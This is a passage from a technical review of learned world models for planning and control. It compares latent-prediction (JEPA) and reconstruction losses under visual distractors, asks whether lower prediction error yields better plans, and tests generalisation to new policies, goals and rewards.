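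Sobal and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, showed this with videos of a moving dot. They added background noise that either changed every frame or stayed fixed within each video, then tested whether a linear readout could locate the dot. With changing noise, every method worked after tuning, but reconstruction did much worse without tuning, while the JEPAs needed no retuning. With fixed noise, the JEPAs failed, while reconstruction still worked across most of the brightness range.

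Their proof takes only a few lines. Let the encoder copy some noise pixels $n$ and ignore the dot, and let the predictor return its input:

$$e(o_t)=e(o_{t+1})=n,\quad f(n,a)=n\quad\Rightarrow\quad \lVert f(e(o_t),a)-e(o_{t+1})\rVert^2=0 .$$

The noise differs between videos and its pixels are independent, so the variance and covariance penalties are also zero if the noise is bright enough. The encoder has technically avoided collapse but learned nothing useful. In principle, SIGReg offers no protection, because copied Gaussian noise can have exactly the distribution that SIGReg enforces. *Slow-Feature Goal Scoring for Planning and Steering Manipulation Policies with World Models* (2026) confirms the problem in practice. When fixed noise was laid over scenes of a robot arm, LeWorldModel learned no dynamics, and a linear readout could not locate the gripper or the cube.

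The calculation above treats features as independent, which real ones often aren't. Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, prove that an ideally trained JEPA chooses the *set* of features $S$ whose present values carry the most information about their own next values,

$$S^*=\arg\max_S\ I\big(S_t;S_{t+1}\big),$$

among the sets that fit the latent state. Take a traffic light that changes at random and a cyclist who rides one step after green and stops one step after red. With room for two bits, the options include:

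| What the latent state keeps | Information about its own next value |
|---|---|
| traffic light and cyclist | 1 bit |
| traffic light and a random pixel | 0 bits |
| two pixels of a fixed stain | 2 bits |

The light is unpredictable, but the latent state can still encode it because it helps predict the cyclist. In controlled experiments, Levy and colleagues found that such a feature became easier to read from the latent state as it became more useful for predicting other features. In this example, though, the stain would still take priority over the light.

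The formula does not include relevance to the task. Pendharkar varied how often a reward-relevant cue repeated from one step to the next without changing its relevance. The JEPA recovered the cue only as it became predictable, while the reconstruction model kept it at every repetition rate.

### Moving backgrounds

The Distracting Control Suite plays videos behind simulated robots, changes the robots' colours and moves the camera. Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, used it to compare losses within a single architecture. Their method, VIBES, maximises

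$$\ln\hat p(z_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t)-\ln \hat p_{\text{adv}}(z_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)+\ln\hat p(r_t\mid z_t,a_t),$$

where $\hat p_{\text{adv}}$ is a second network, the adversary, that sees the whole history. If the encoder discards something needed to predict the next latent state, the adversary predicts better than the model and the objective falls. The last term asks for accurate rewards. These are the average returns after 500,000 steps, over five runs and with background videos that the agents had not seen in training:

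| Training loss | Mean of six tasks | Reacher | Cheetah run | Walker walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIBES | 701 | 930 | 489 | 574 |
| VIBES without the adversary | 606 | 925 | 436 | 556 |
| Reconstruction, same architecture | 417 | 360 | 469 | 639 |
| DreamerV3, 12-million version | 277 | 332 | 309 | 547 |

Reconstruction did much worse on average, but it scored almost the same on Cheetah and had the higher mean on Walker, where the confidence intervals overlap. Freed and colleagues do not settle why it stays competitive on some tasks. DreamerV3 scored lower, so comparing two complete agents would have exaggerated the effect of the loss. The models trained with reconstruction also learned to predict rewards, so the experiment tests the effect of adding pixel reconstruction, not of removing the task signal.

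Static backgrounds did much less harm. When Freed and colleagues put photographs of real rooms behind a robot arm, the same version of DreamerV3 scored 607 at lifting a cube and 851 at turning a tap. VIBES scored 562 and 757, with no significant difference on either task. About 41% of the nearest neighbours of DreamerV3's latent states had the same room in the background, compared with 6–8% for VIBES and about 1% expected by chance, so DreamerV3 had stored the background but could still control the arm. A version with 0.7 million parameters instead of 10.5 million scored only 435 and 105. This fits the explanation from principal components that storing the background does the most damage when little capacity is left over.

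A complex enough background can hurt a model that reconstructs pixels, even if the background is predictable. *Policy-shaped prediction* (2024) tested DreamerV3 with elaborate backgrounds that depended on the agent's actions. Drawing the background left the model worse at drawing the agent, whose body became blurred or vanished, especially where the result of a movement was uncertain.

### Losses that make the latent state follow actions

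JEPAs don't have this trouble with complexity, but a very simple moving distractor can make them fail. *CF-JEPA* (Byrd, Wright and Ha, 2026) added two plain rectangles that slid along the edge of the image at constant speed and never covered the objects in the task. With the rectangles present in both training and testing, LeWorldModel's success rate on Push-T was 1%, compared with a published 96% on clean images.

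The proposed remedy divides the 192-number latent state into a controllable part of 128 numbers and an uncontrollable part of 64. A small network learns to estimate each action from two successive controllable parts, $\hat a_t=\psi(z^c_t,z^c_{t+1})$. A second network learns to estimate the action from the uncontrollable parts, while the encoder is trained to make those estimates inaccurate. The planner measures distance to the goal using only the controllable part. The table also includes SMWM, a related model that estimates actions from the whole latent state and omits SIGReg.

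| Task | LeWorldModel, clean | LeWorldModel, distractors | SMWM, distractors | CF-JEPA, distractors | CF-JEPA, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 86% | 7% | 10% | 48% | 61% |
| Push-T | 96% | 1% | 86% | 87% | 78% |
| Two-Room | 87% | 33% | 98% | 95% | 95% |

With two distractor rectangles, recovering actions was enough on Push-T and Two-Room, and the division added nothing. The division helped on Reacher, where the arm is thin, and when there were more distractors. With 64 rectangles on Push-T, CF-JEPA reached 57% success and SMWM 27%. But the division lowered success on clean images, by 25 percentage points on Reacher and 18 on Push-T. Byrd and colleagues suspect that in a clean Push-T scene, where everything is controllable, SIGReg forces useful information into the part that the planner ignores.

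Success on a fourth task, moving a cube, didn't change even when Byrd and colleagues moved the robot out of the camera's view, because the controller needs only the goal. This makes the task less informative, so they added one in which the model has to detect the arm's position. With 16 rectangles, CF-JEPA brought a cube to within 2 cm of its target in 35% of trials, compared with 22% for SMWM and 21% for LeWorldModel.

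Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-JEPA*, recover the action from the *difference* between successive latent states:

$$\mathcal L=\lVert\hat z_{t+1}-z_{t+1}\rVert^2+\lambda\,\lVert D(z_{t+1}-z_t)-a_t\rVert^2 .$$

Delta-JEPA needs no SIGReg because if the encoder collapsed, the difference between latent states would always be zero and the decoder $D$ could not recover the action from it. Using the difference also prevents the encoder from passing the action to the decoder through the second latent state without representing the movement properly. On ordinary scenes, Delta-JEPA did better than LeWorldModel at moving a cube (79% to 64%) and on Push-T (89% to 85%), and about the same on Reacher. A fixed stain would cancel out of the difference, so the loss should force the model to represent something that moves as well. However, the model could still represent the stain, which would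 take up space in the latent state.

*Dueling World Models* applies a related idea after training. It subtracts the average prediction over all actions,

$$f(z,a)-\frac1{|A|}\sum_{a'}f(z,a'),$$

which cancels whatever happens regardless of the action. This works on a frozen model, but not for distractors that move with the action, like those in *Policy-shaped prediction*.

All of these methods favour what the agent controls, but the agent also needs to know about some things it can't control. In the two-ball task from Zhu and colleagues, an action-based loss should help with the controlled ball, which LeWorldModel lost, but a planner that considers only what the agent controls would ignore the ball it has to avoid. Freed and colleagues suggest that the same bias explains why many methods fail at Reacher among distractors, where the arm's target determines the reward but is never affected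 by actions. CF-JEPA explicitly assumes that the uncontrollable part of the world never affects the controllable part, which would not hold for a robot working beside a person.

### Which loss suits which conditions

Reconstruction is a reasonable choice when the scene is fairly clean or its background is static, the latent state has spare capacity, and rewards are rare or not yet known. It is also safer when a task may depend on something unpredictable that the agent can't influence, like Pendharkar's cue. Latent prediction has the advantage when the background is large and unpredictable, the important objects are tiny, or generating images takes too much computation. If predictable distractors are likely, latent prediction also needs a signal from actions or rewards that covers whatever matters to the task.

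Designers can also combine the losses. *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) trains one agent to predict both the next observation and future latent states. *Make the Pertinent Salient* keeps reconstruction but uses segmentation masks to limit it to the relevant parts of the image, which someone must specify.

A decisive experiment would separate the type of target from its timing. It would train four versions of one agent to predict current pixels, next pixels, the current embedding or the next embedding, with the same encoder, memory, prediction network, policy training, data and tuning budget. It would run each version at several latent sizes, because capacity changes the result so much, and both with and without reward gradients. The scenes should include fixed, smoothly moving, random and action-dependent distractors, as well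 as small objects that matter to the task. CF-JEPA's tests covered only one kind of distractor and had no reconstructing baseline, while NE-Dreamer's had no next-pixel version.

Experiments also need to vary training and testing conditions separately. *World Models with Configurable Perception* (2026) found that planning success fell substantially when models trained on clean scenes were tested with moving distractors. This is a different problem from learning among distractors, and return alone would not show which problem caused a failure. *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency* (An, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a useful extra measurement. It applies the same actions from a clean and an altered view of the same history, then measures how far apart the predicted latent states end up. A collapsed model would pass that test perfectly, so the paper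 also checks that rollouts from different states stay apart.

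## Does lower prediction error lead to better decisions?

Prediction error is the easiest way to compare world models, because it requires only recorded data. In 2020, Lambert and colleagues tested whether it predicts reward. They trained 1,000 models of a pole balanced on a cart and 2,400 of a running robot called the half-cheetah, and planned with each one. Models that assigned a higher likelihood to recordings of an expert tended to earn more reward. The trend disappeared on data that covered the whole state space. Training a model for longer could also lower its reward while its validation loss was still slowly improving.

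They tried giving more weight to transitions close to an expert's path. This helped with small datasets, but it requires knowing a good path in advance. Many other remedies followed, including new value-aware losses. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) proposed a taxonomy of them in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

Lambert's models predicted physical quantities such as angles and speeds. A JEPA predicts latent states that its own encoder produces, so its error has no fixed unit. It was unclear whether the same mismatch would appear in JEPAs, and several studies tested this in 2026.

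### More accurate models with the same success rate

Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, tested LeWorldModel, the small JEPA with a Gaussian regulariser. To get errors in physical units, they trained a decoder $D$ to read the true state $s$ from the latent states of real frames. They then froze the decoder and applied it to both real and predicted latent states:

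$$E_{\text{repr}}=d\big(D(e(o_{t+1})),s_{t+1}\big),\qquad E_{\text{pred}}=d\big(D(\hat z_{t+1}),s_{t+1}\big).$$

Here $d$ is a normalised squared error. $E_{\text{pred}}$ is the one-step prediction error, and $E_{\text{pred}}-E_{\text{repr}}$ is the part that the predictor adds.

In each of three runs, they trained the released model for five more epochs and saved a checkpoint after every epoch. The table shows the averages on Push-T, with the last column covering starting positions that are rare in the training data.

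| Extra epochs | Change in prediction error | Planning success | Success from rare positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| 1 | −32% | 94.4% | 89.2% |
| 2 | −37% | 93.6% | 85.8% |
| 3 | −38% | 94.2% | 86.7% |
| 4 | −39% | 94.7% | 88.3% |
| 5 | −40% | 94.7% | 87.5% |

The first epoch improved both prediction and planning. After that, prediction error kept falling in every run, but planning success stayed flat. Across the fifteen checkpoints from epochs one to five, the correlation between the two was −0.010.

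A model with 94% success has little room to improve, so Cheung and He also report success from rare positions (last column). This started at 80%, which left plenty of room, but it also stopped rising after the first epoch. Only 40 test cases fell into this group, so differences of one or two points mean little.

The relationship also varied between tasks:

| Task | Change in prediction error | Change in success, in points (95% interval) |
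|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | −93% | −0.7 (−4.2 to +3.1) |
| Push-T | −40% | +4.9 (+1.1 to +8.9) |
| Cube | −0.3% | +1.1 (−4.7 to +6.7) |

Percentage changes in error aren't comparable across tasks, so this table is weaker evidence than the Push-T checkpoints. On Cube, nearly all the measured error came from the decoder, which makes that row almost uninformative.

Cheung and He also measured how much the unmodified model's success rate varies across evaluation seeds. It ranged from 84% to 96% on Push-T, from 82% to 88% on Two-Room, and from 58% to 84% on Cube. The 26-point range on Cube is more than five times the largest improvement in the study. A comparison based on one seed could easily show a ten-point gain even if the model had not improved.

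The researchers nearly attributed a 92% drop in error on Two-Room to a new loss that trains the encoder to predict the physical state. But five epochs of ordinary training cut the error by 93%, so the new loss did not explain the drop.

In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, Singh (2026) found a stranger pattern in an independent reproduction of LeWorldModel on Two-Room. The table compares three checkpoints on goals that a recorded trajectory reached after 25 or 100 steps. A model that assumed nothing moves would have an error of 1.

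| Checkpoint | One-step error | Success, 25 steps | Success, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's earlier version | 0.83 | 78% | 54% |
| Released LeWorldModel | 0.41 | 84% | 12% |
| Singh's corrected version | 0.12 | 94% | 20% |

More accurate models were better at reaching nearby goals, but not distant ones. When each agent had 50 steps to reach the goal, the two more accurate models overshot distant goals and, on average, finished farther from them than random actions did. Allowing 150 steps raised the success rate to 80% for the least accurate model, but only to 14% and 26% for the other two.

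This doesn't show that accuracy is harmful. The least accurate model takes one frame at a time as input and the others take three, which could explain the difference. Each checkpoint also comes from a single training run. Singh's follow-up, *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), argues that reaching distant goals requires no additions to the model, and that the problem lies in the objective the planner minimises.

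### Errors that change the choice of plan

A planner only compares plans, so errors that change their order matter much more than others. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner needs to get as close as possible to its dock, and three plans would leave it 1, 2 and 3 metres away. A "shifted" model predicts 6, 7 and 8 metres, while a "reversed" model predicts 2.2, 2.0 and 1.8. The mean squared error is 25 for the shifted model and 0.96 for the reversed one. Yet a planner using the shifted model picks the best plan, while one using the reversed model picks the worst.

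Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, separate these two kinds of error. Take $K$ plans from the same starting state. Let $z_j$ be the latent state that plan $j$ really leads to, $p_j$ the predicted one, $\varepsilon_j=p_j-z_j$ the error, and $\bar \varepsilon$ the average error over all the plans. Then

$$\frac1K\sum_j\lVert \varepsilon_j\rVert^2=\lVert\bar \varepsilon\rVert^2+\frac1K\sum_j\lVert \varepsilon_j-\bar \varepsilon\rVert^2 .$$

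The cross term vanishes because the deviations $\varepsilon_j-\bar \varepsilon$ sum to zero. The first term on the right is the error that all plans share, and the second is the error in the differences between plans. All of the shifted model's error is in the first term, and all of the reversed model's error is in the second.

Min and colleagues measured both parts for four models (PLDM, DreamerV3, and the DINOv2-based DINO-WM and PreJEPA) on four tasks. For each task, they ran 300 plans in the simulator from each of 256 starting states. The shared part was larger in 14 of the 16 model-task combinations.

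They then used the real outcomes to correct one part of the error at a time. In six of those 14 combinations, correcting the differences led to better choices than correcting the shared part, even though it left more total error. Both the model's ranking of the plans and the quality of its top 30 were better. Correcting the shared part did not clearly lead to better choices in any of the 16.

An earlier test on fewer starting states gives an extreme example. For DINO-WM on Reacher, correcting the shared part removed 92% of the squared error but left the rank correlation between predicted cost and real outcome at about 0.63. Correcting the differences removed only 8% of the error but raised the correlation to 0.84.

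Shared error can still matter. When the planner minimises squared distance to the goal, a shared error $\bar \varepsilon$ changes the cost difference between plans $i$ and $j$ by

$$2\,\bar \varepsilon\cdot(p_i-p_j).$$

If the shifted model had been wrong by 5 metres in the other direction, it would have predicted positions of −4, −3 and −2, past the dock, and the worst plan would have looked best. In a separate test, Min and colleagues had LeWorldModel choose 30 plans and executed the average of their actions. Correcting the shared part worked better on Push-T and Reacher, with no clear difference on the other two tasks. So there is no general rule about which part to fix first.

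Training on squared error can also teach a model to understate the differences between plans. Compare the predicted differences with the real ones. If $g$ is the ratio of their sizes and $c$ is the cosine of the angle between them, the relative error is

$$1+g^2-2gc=(1-c^2)+(g-c)^2 .$$

For any fixed $c \ge 0$, the error is lowest at $g=c$. A model that gets the direction mostly wrong, with $c=0.4$ for example, therefore has the lowest error when it shrinks its predicted differences to 40% of their real size. When Min and colleagues trained LeWorldModel further on Push-T, $g$ fell from 0.71 to 0.25 for predictions 100 time steps ahead, while the direction did not clearly improve.

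### When perfect predictions would not help

Min and colleagues also ranked LeWorldModel's plans using the latent states of the real outcomes, which a perfect predictor would produce. The table shows how well each ranking matched the physical results.

| Task | Rank correlation, predicted outcomes | Rank correlation, real outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.46 | 0.98 |
| Push-T | 0.19 | 0.63 |
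| Two-Room | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Cube | 0.02 | 0.03 |

A better predictor could improve the choice of plan a lot on Reacher and Push-T, but it would make almost no difference on Cube, because distance in the latent space there is a very poor guide to which plan leaves the cube closest to its target. The same was true of the other four models. LeWorldModel still completed 64% of Cube episodes in the same study, so the early stages of the search, or replanning, presumably make up for some of this.

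Turning this diagnosis into a better agent has been hard. Min and colleagues compared six training losses on four tasks, with three seeds each. Some losses improved the predicted differences, most clearly on Reacher, where one cut the relative error by 8.4%. Success there changed by −2.3 points, with an interval from −8.1 to +3.5. They tested two of the new losses in closed loop, and neither produced a confirmed gain over ordinary training on any task.

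Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, looked for a better measure than prediction error. Adding a constant to every predicted cost, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change which plan is cheapest. Lu and colleagues therefore find the scale and offset that best fit the predicted costs to the real ones and count only the remaining error. As a fraction of the spread in real costs, this *decision-relevant residual* is

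$$\sqrt{1-\rho^2},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between predicted and real costs, if positive.

Further training reduced the prediction error of LeWorldModel and DINO-WM in all 18 combinations of model, task and training recipe. Larger reductions tended to go with better choices of plan (a rank correlation of 0.61), and the correlation was stronger for reductions in the new measure (0.82). Both figures rest on only 18 points from six starting models, but they suggest that ordinary prediction error is still a rough guide to how well a model chooses plans.

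The same reduction in prediction error can improve a model's choices by different amounts. In two of the 18 cases, training cut the error by 23%. For DINO-WM on Push-T, this closed 57% of the gap between the model's choices and those it would make with perfect predictions. For LeWorldModel on Cube, it closed 8%, which is within the noise. Even on Push-T, the success rate did not rise when the agent could replan, going from 91% to 90%.

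Lu and colleagues also averaged the standardised costs from three separately trained copies of a model, so that some of their errors cancel out. On Push-T, this raised LeWorldModel's success rate from 89.6% to 92.0%. A single copy with three times as many samples reached 89.3%. Over nine comparisons, however, averaging added only half a percentage point.

### Scores that need no prediction

Two video frames a second apart usually look similar, so a model can score well on future prediction by predicting that nothing changes. *Prediction or Persistence?* (Maheshwari, 2026) measured how much of the score comes from this. In each of 27,000 trials, a model was given a clip of someone doing household tasks and had to pick the true continuation from eleven clips of the same video, where chance is 9.1%. Maheshwari then repeated the trials with the predictor switched off, so that the model picked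 the clip most similar to the one it had been given.

| Model | With predictor | Without predictor |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 73.6% | 44.4% |
| V-JEPA 2, 600 million parameters | 43.7% | 39.6% |
| V-JEPA 2, 300 million parameters | 42.4% | 39.6% |
| DINO-WM | 13.6% | 31.5% |

V-JEPA 2 scores more than four times chance, but its predictor adds only three or four percentage points. On one-second clips, the smaller version scores higher without its predictor (50.0%) than with it (45.2%). V-JEPA 2.1's predictor adds 29 points, so the test can detect a useful predictor.

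DINO-WM's predictor takes Push-T actions as input, and these videos have none, so its result is not a fair measure of the model. The experiment also doesn't test control. V-JEPA 2-AC, the version of V-JEPA 2 used to control robot arms, has a different predictor trained on robot data.

### Model exploitation by the planner

A planner that exploits its model picks a plan because the model underestimates its cost. If $L$ plans are equally good and the model's errors are independent with standard deviation $\sigma$, the model underestimates the cost of the chosen plan by an amount that grows roughly as

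$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln L}.$$

This is known as the *optimizer's curse*, and it means that a more thorough search can make model exploitation worse.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, executed the planner's best plan after every round of CEM. For DINO-WM on the Wall task, success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after the standard 30 rounds and 28% after 60. The predicted cost fell throughout. After 30 rounds, the final plan failed on 52% of the problems that the planner had solved at some point in its search.

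Of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, seven ended up failing 14% to 68% of the problems they had solved earlier. The other six failed at most 8% of theirs. Restricting actions to the range in the training data reduced this failure rate to 37% on Wall but left it at 16% on Cube. The predicted cost barely helped to identify these failures, because the planner had already minimised it.

As a remedy, Tian and colleagues train a small network to estimate actions from pairs of successive latent states, then penalize plans whose actions disagree with the network's estimates for the predicted states. The world models predict one state for every five actions, and many sets of five actions lead to the same state, so the check compares only the sum of the five actions. The penalty raised success on Wall from 39% to 76% and increased planning time by at most 3.1%. Incorrect position labels in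 the released data caused part of the problem on Wall, and a model fine-tuned on corrected labels reached 82%.

The Wall figures are for a single plan without replanning. With replanning, the check raised LeWorldModel's success on Cube from 70% to 81%. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026), replanning alone raised success on PointMaze from 77% to 91%. Searching over more plans can also help. On Push-T without replanning, success was 12.5% with a small search and 67.4% with the standard one. The best amount of search depends on the model and task.

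*CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in planners that follow the gradient of the predicted cost. The study used H-JEPA, the hierarchical model, to steer a four-legged robot through a simulated maze, and measured how far the robot ended up from its current target in latent space. This real error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 gradient steps, but was still 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90. The predicted error kept falling, and the gap between real and predicted error nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

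The reason is visible in the gradient. Write the predicted cost of a plan $a$ as the real cost minus an underestimate, $\hat C(a)=C(a)-u(a)$. The planner then moves in the direction

$$-\nabla\hat C(a)=-\nabla C(a)+\nabla u(a).$$

The first term improves the plan, and the second increases the amount by which the model underestimates the plan's cost. Comparing a fixed set of plans is less demanding because the model only needs to make similar errors on all of them.

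Liu and colleagues tested this by giving the same model eight plans at a time from three different sources:

| Source of the plans | Rank correlation with real results | How often the model picked the best of eight | Real error of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | −0.03 | 12% | 24.3 |
| Recorded actions from similar states | 0.41 | 27% | 30.1 |
| Network that proposes plans for the goal | 0.28 | 22% | 23.0 |

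Picking at random would find the best of eight plans 12.5% of the time, so the model's rankings were useless after gradient search but informative for the other two sources. This difference may be partly because optimised plans for the same goal are similar and therefore harder to rank. Recorded actions were the easiest to rank but led to the worst results because they ignored the goal.

CriticJEPA therefore uses a network trained on recorded trajectories to propose plans and the world model to choose among them. With 100 proposals and no gradient steps, the real error was 20.2, lower than at any tested stage of the gradient search. Dreamer 4 likewise limits exploitation by staying close to recorded behaviour when it trains a policy.

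### Where accuracy still matters

Correcting a large prediction error can improve planning, as it did in Cheung and He's first epoch of extra training. Their model also predicted less accurately and planned less successfully from positions that were rare in its data. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, ordinary further training on Push-T raised the share of near-optimal choices by 17 percentage points for LeWorldModel and 31 for DINO-WM. With replanning, success rose in 9 of the 13 combinations they tested, although most gains were small.

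These comparisons all use encoders that retain useful information. Min and colleagues also examined versions of LeWorldModel without the Gaussian regulariser, whose encoders had collapsed. Their latent prediction error was about two millionths, more than four orders of magnitude lower than that of models whose encoders had not collapsed, but success fell on all four tasks, from 92% to 2% in the worst case. Raw latent error therefore can't show which of two models with different encoders is better.

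The tasks are small simulations with one or two moving objects, and most of the closed-loop tests use goals only about 25 steps away. The success rate is often close to 90% before any extra training, so better predictions have little room to raise it. Better predictions might matter more on harder tasks, where a robot has to make many precise movements in a row.

Cheung and He measured prediction error over a single step from a real observation, while a planner chains several predictions together. They expect that measuring error over whole rollouts would show how far their result generalises. Min et al. and Lu et al. measured error at the end of full 25-step plans, and lower error still did not reliably lead to better choices.

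## Does the model still work for new policies, goals and rewards?

Most of the planning tests so far used the same kind of task that the model's training data came from, but in practice things change. The maker of a robot vacuum cleaner might update the robot's policy so that it cleans in spirals instead of rows. The owner might give it a new goal, such as waiting by the front door, or a new reward that counts quietness as much as removing dirt. The flat works the same way in all three cases, so a perfect simulator would handle them all.

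A goal is a simple kind of reward, worth 1 in the goal state and 0 everywhere else. The difference matters because a user can specify a goal with a picture, which the encoder can already process, while other rewards need a formula or a new predictor. The training objectives offer different things for each change:

| Family | New policy | New goal | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive representations | predicts the results of any actions | swap the goal image | fit a reward predictor, if the latent state kept the relevant facts |
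| Recurrent belief state | predicts the results of any actions | train a new policy in imagination | fit a reward predictor and train a new policy in imagination |
| Control-oriented | accurate values for policies like those that collected the data | counts as a new reward, unless training covered many goals | nothing, unless another loss kept the relevant facts |
| Generative | accepts any policy that acts on images | compare generated frames with the goal | compute the reward from the frames |

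All of this depends on the data, because a training loss only measures errors on the states and actions that the data contain.

### New policies

The planning guarantee of value equivalence covers every deterministic policy, but MuZero trains only on the actions of its own past policies. He and colleagues tested how far its accuracy extends beyond them. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, and saved each model at several stages of training. For a sequence of $h$ actions, they measured

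$$\Big|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k}-\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k\hat r_{t+k}\Big| ,$$

the gap between the rewards that the actions really earn and the rewards that the model predicts.

For the agent's own policy, the model's error was close to zero over short horizons but grew with each step, even within the 5 to 10 steps on which the model had trained. Across all possible sequences of four actions (eight in Cart Pole), the error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. Models from early in training were also bad at evaluating the better policies that the same agent learned later, at least in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, so a search could overlook those policies.

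To test the model without guidance, He and colleagues replaced the policy network's prior in the search with a uniform one, and the value network with random rollouts in the model. This "free search" worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though much worse than the same search with the true simulator. It failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout.

The policy prior normally hides this weakness by steering the search away from the actions for which the model is least accurate. In MuZero's search rule, the bonus for trying an action is proportional to its prior probability. If the policy network gives one of four actions a probability of 1%, that action's bonus is 25 times smaller than under a uniform prior, so the search rarely tries it. In Cart Pole, the trajectories that the search simulated had smaller value errors with the learned prior than with the uniform one.

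The free-search test is harsher than normal play. When MuZero's search used its value network and prior, it beat the policy network alone throughout training in all three environments. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) also found that, in two board games and three Atari games, MuZero still played well when its dynamics network became inaccurate over long rollouts, because planning corrected the errors. So the model can improve its own agent's play and still be a poor choice for comparing policies trained by others.

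The most obvious way to make the model more accurate for unfamiliar policies is to add a latent prediction loss. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that this gave the largest gain of EfficientZero's three changes to MuZero. But that gain was in game scores, which don't show whether the model became more accurate for unfamiliar policies. He et al. suspect that richer losses would help when data are scarce, but they didn't test any.

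### New goals

*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested new goals with eight variants of four common tasks. Each variant keeps the original physics. Every position, angle and action is familiar on its own, but the combinations are rare in the training data. In Push-T, for example, the recorded agent almost always moves towards the block. In the Avoid-T variant, the agent must go to a corner without touching the block.

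The five models were LeWorldModel, SMWM (which learns to recover actions from its latent states), DINO-WM, and two generative models, DriftWorld and IRASim. Nam and colleagues also trained predictors on the true positions and angles instead of images, and the last column shows the one with LeWorldModel's predictor architecture. Each model trained only on the original task, which is shown in bold. All figures are success rates in percent.

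| Task | LeWorldModel | SMWM | DINO-WM | DriftWorld | IRASim | True state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **TwoRoom** | 89 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 76 | 100 |
| Follow a bent route | 81 | 100 | 100 | 73 | 62 | 100 |
| **Push-T** | 85 | 85 | 74 | 43 | 5 | 93 |
| Avoid the block | 27 | 85 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Lay the block across the target | 46 | 32 | 41 | 19 | 4 | 71 |
| Push the block away | 57 | 51 | 42 | 14 | 5 | 81 |
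| **Insert a peg** | 27 | 70 | 35 | 63 | 2 | 74 |
| Move around the box | 28 | 74 | 37 | 69 | 35 | 92 |
| Extract the peg | 6 | 24 | 11 | 19 | 9 | 17 |
| **Move a cube** | 31 | 73 | 60 | 31 | 11 | 30 |
| Move only the gripper | 7 | 75 | 89 | 49 | 6 | 95 |
| Grip the cube by its edges | 27 | 52 | 55 | 35 | 7 | 19 |

With the true state as input, success stayed the same or rose in all four variants without contact, and fell in all four that required handling an object. Nam and colleagues explain that the model can generalise when the variables that determine the outcome form a familiar combination. In free space, the agent's next position depends only on its current position and action, and that pair may be familiar even if its combination with the block's position is new. During contact, the outcome depends on all three.

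LeWorldModel succeeded 27% of the time on Avoid-T, while a similar predictor given the true state succeeded 100% of the time. The problem was probably in the learned latent space rather than in predicting the motion.

Prediction error often did not reveal the problem. The table below shows each model's error on the new task divided by its error on the original task, for a single prediction covering five time steps.

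| Model and change of goal | Error compared with the original task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| DriftWorld, Push-T to Avoid-T | 0.71 times | 43% → 0% |
| DINO-WM, Push-T to Avoid-T | 1.14 times | 74% → 11% |
| DriftWorld, TwoRoom to bent route | 0.01 times | 90% → 73% |
| SMWM, cube to gripper only | 84 times | 73% → 75% |

DriftWorld predicts pixels, and its pixel error can be low even when it makes a small but important mistake, such as putting the agent in the wrong place. By contrast, SMWM's error grew enormously, but planning with it still worked, perhaps because there are many successful ways to move through free space.

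Data from skilled behaviour can also make a model ignore actions, as some video models do. Suppose that all the recordings come from a deterministic policy $\pi$, and that $T(s,a)$ is the true next state. A model that predicts

$$\hat T(s,a)=T\big(s,\pi(s)\big)\qquad\text{for every action }a$$

has zero training error, since the recorded action was always $\pi(s)$. A planner can't use this model, because every plan appears to have the same result. Real data are more varied, so Nam and colleagues looked for a partial version of the effect. They kept the state fixed, swapped the recorded action for others from the training range, and measured how much LeWorldModel's internal representation changed. It changed less where the recorded behaviour was most predictable, for instance where the Push-T agent was heading for the block. Low sensitivity doesn't prove that a prediction is wrong, but it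 fits the failure on Avoid-T.

These tests allowed at most two rounds of planning per episode, and more frequent replanning might have turned some failures into successes. IRASim's Push-T results provide little evidence about how it handles new goals, because it hardly ever succeeded at the original task.

### New rewards

Models that train without rewards should have an advantage here. In *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared their model PLDM, a JEPA with variance and covariance penalties, to five model-free methods that also learn from recordings without rewards. They used 23 datasets from two navigation environments.

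With plentiful, good data, PLDM reached 80% of goals in a two-room task, while the other methods reached 86% to 100%. When no recorded trajectory passed through the door between the rooms, PLDM fell to 34% and the four goal-conditioned methods fell to between 8% and 26%. The fifth method, HILP, reached every goal. It learns a latent space in which distance reflects travel time, along with a policy that can move in any direction in that space. PLDM needed the least data, succeeding almost half the time with only a few thousand recorded steps. It was also the only method that worked in mazes it had never seen, even when trained on just five layouts.

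Sobal and colleagues then changed the task without any retraining. A second agent chased the first, and the planner had to keep away from it. They did this by reversing the sign of the cost:

$$\min_a\sum_t\lVert\hat z_t-z_{\text{goal}}\rVert\quad\longrightarrow\quad\max_a\sum_t\lVert\hat z_t-z_{\text{chaser}}\rVert .$$

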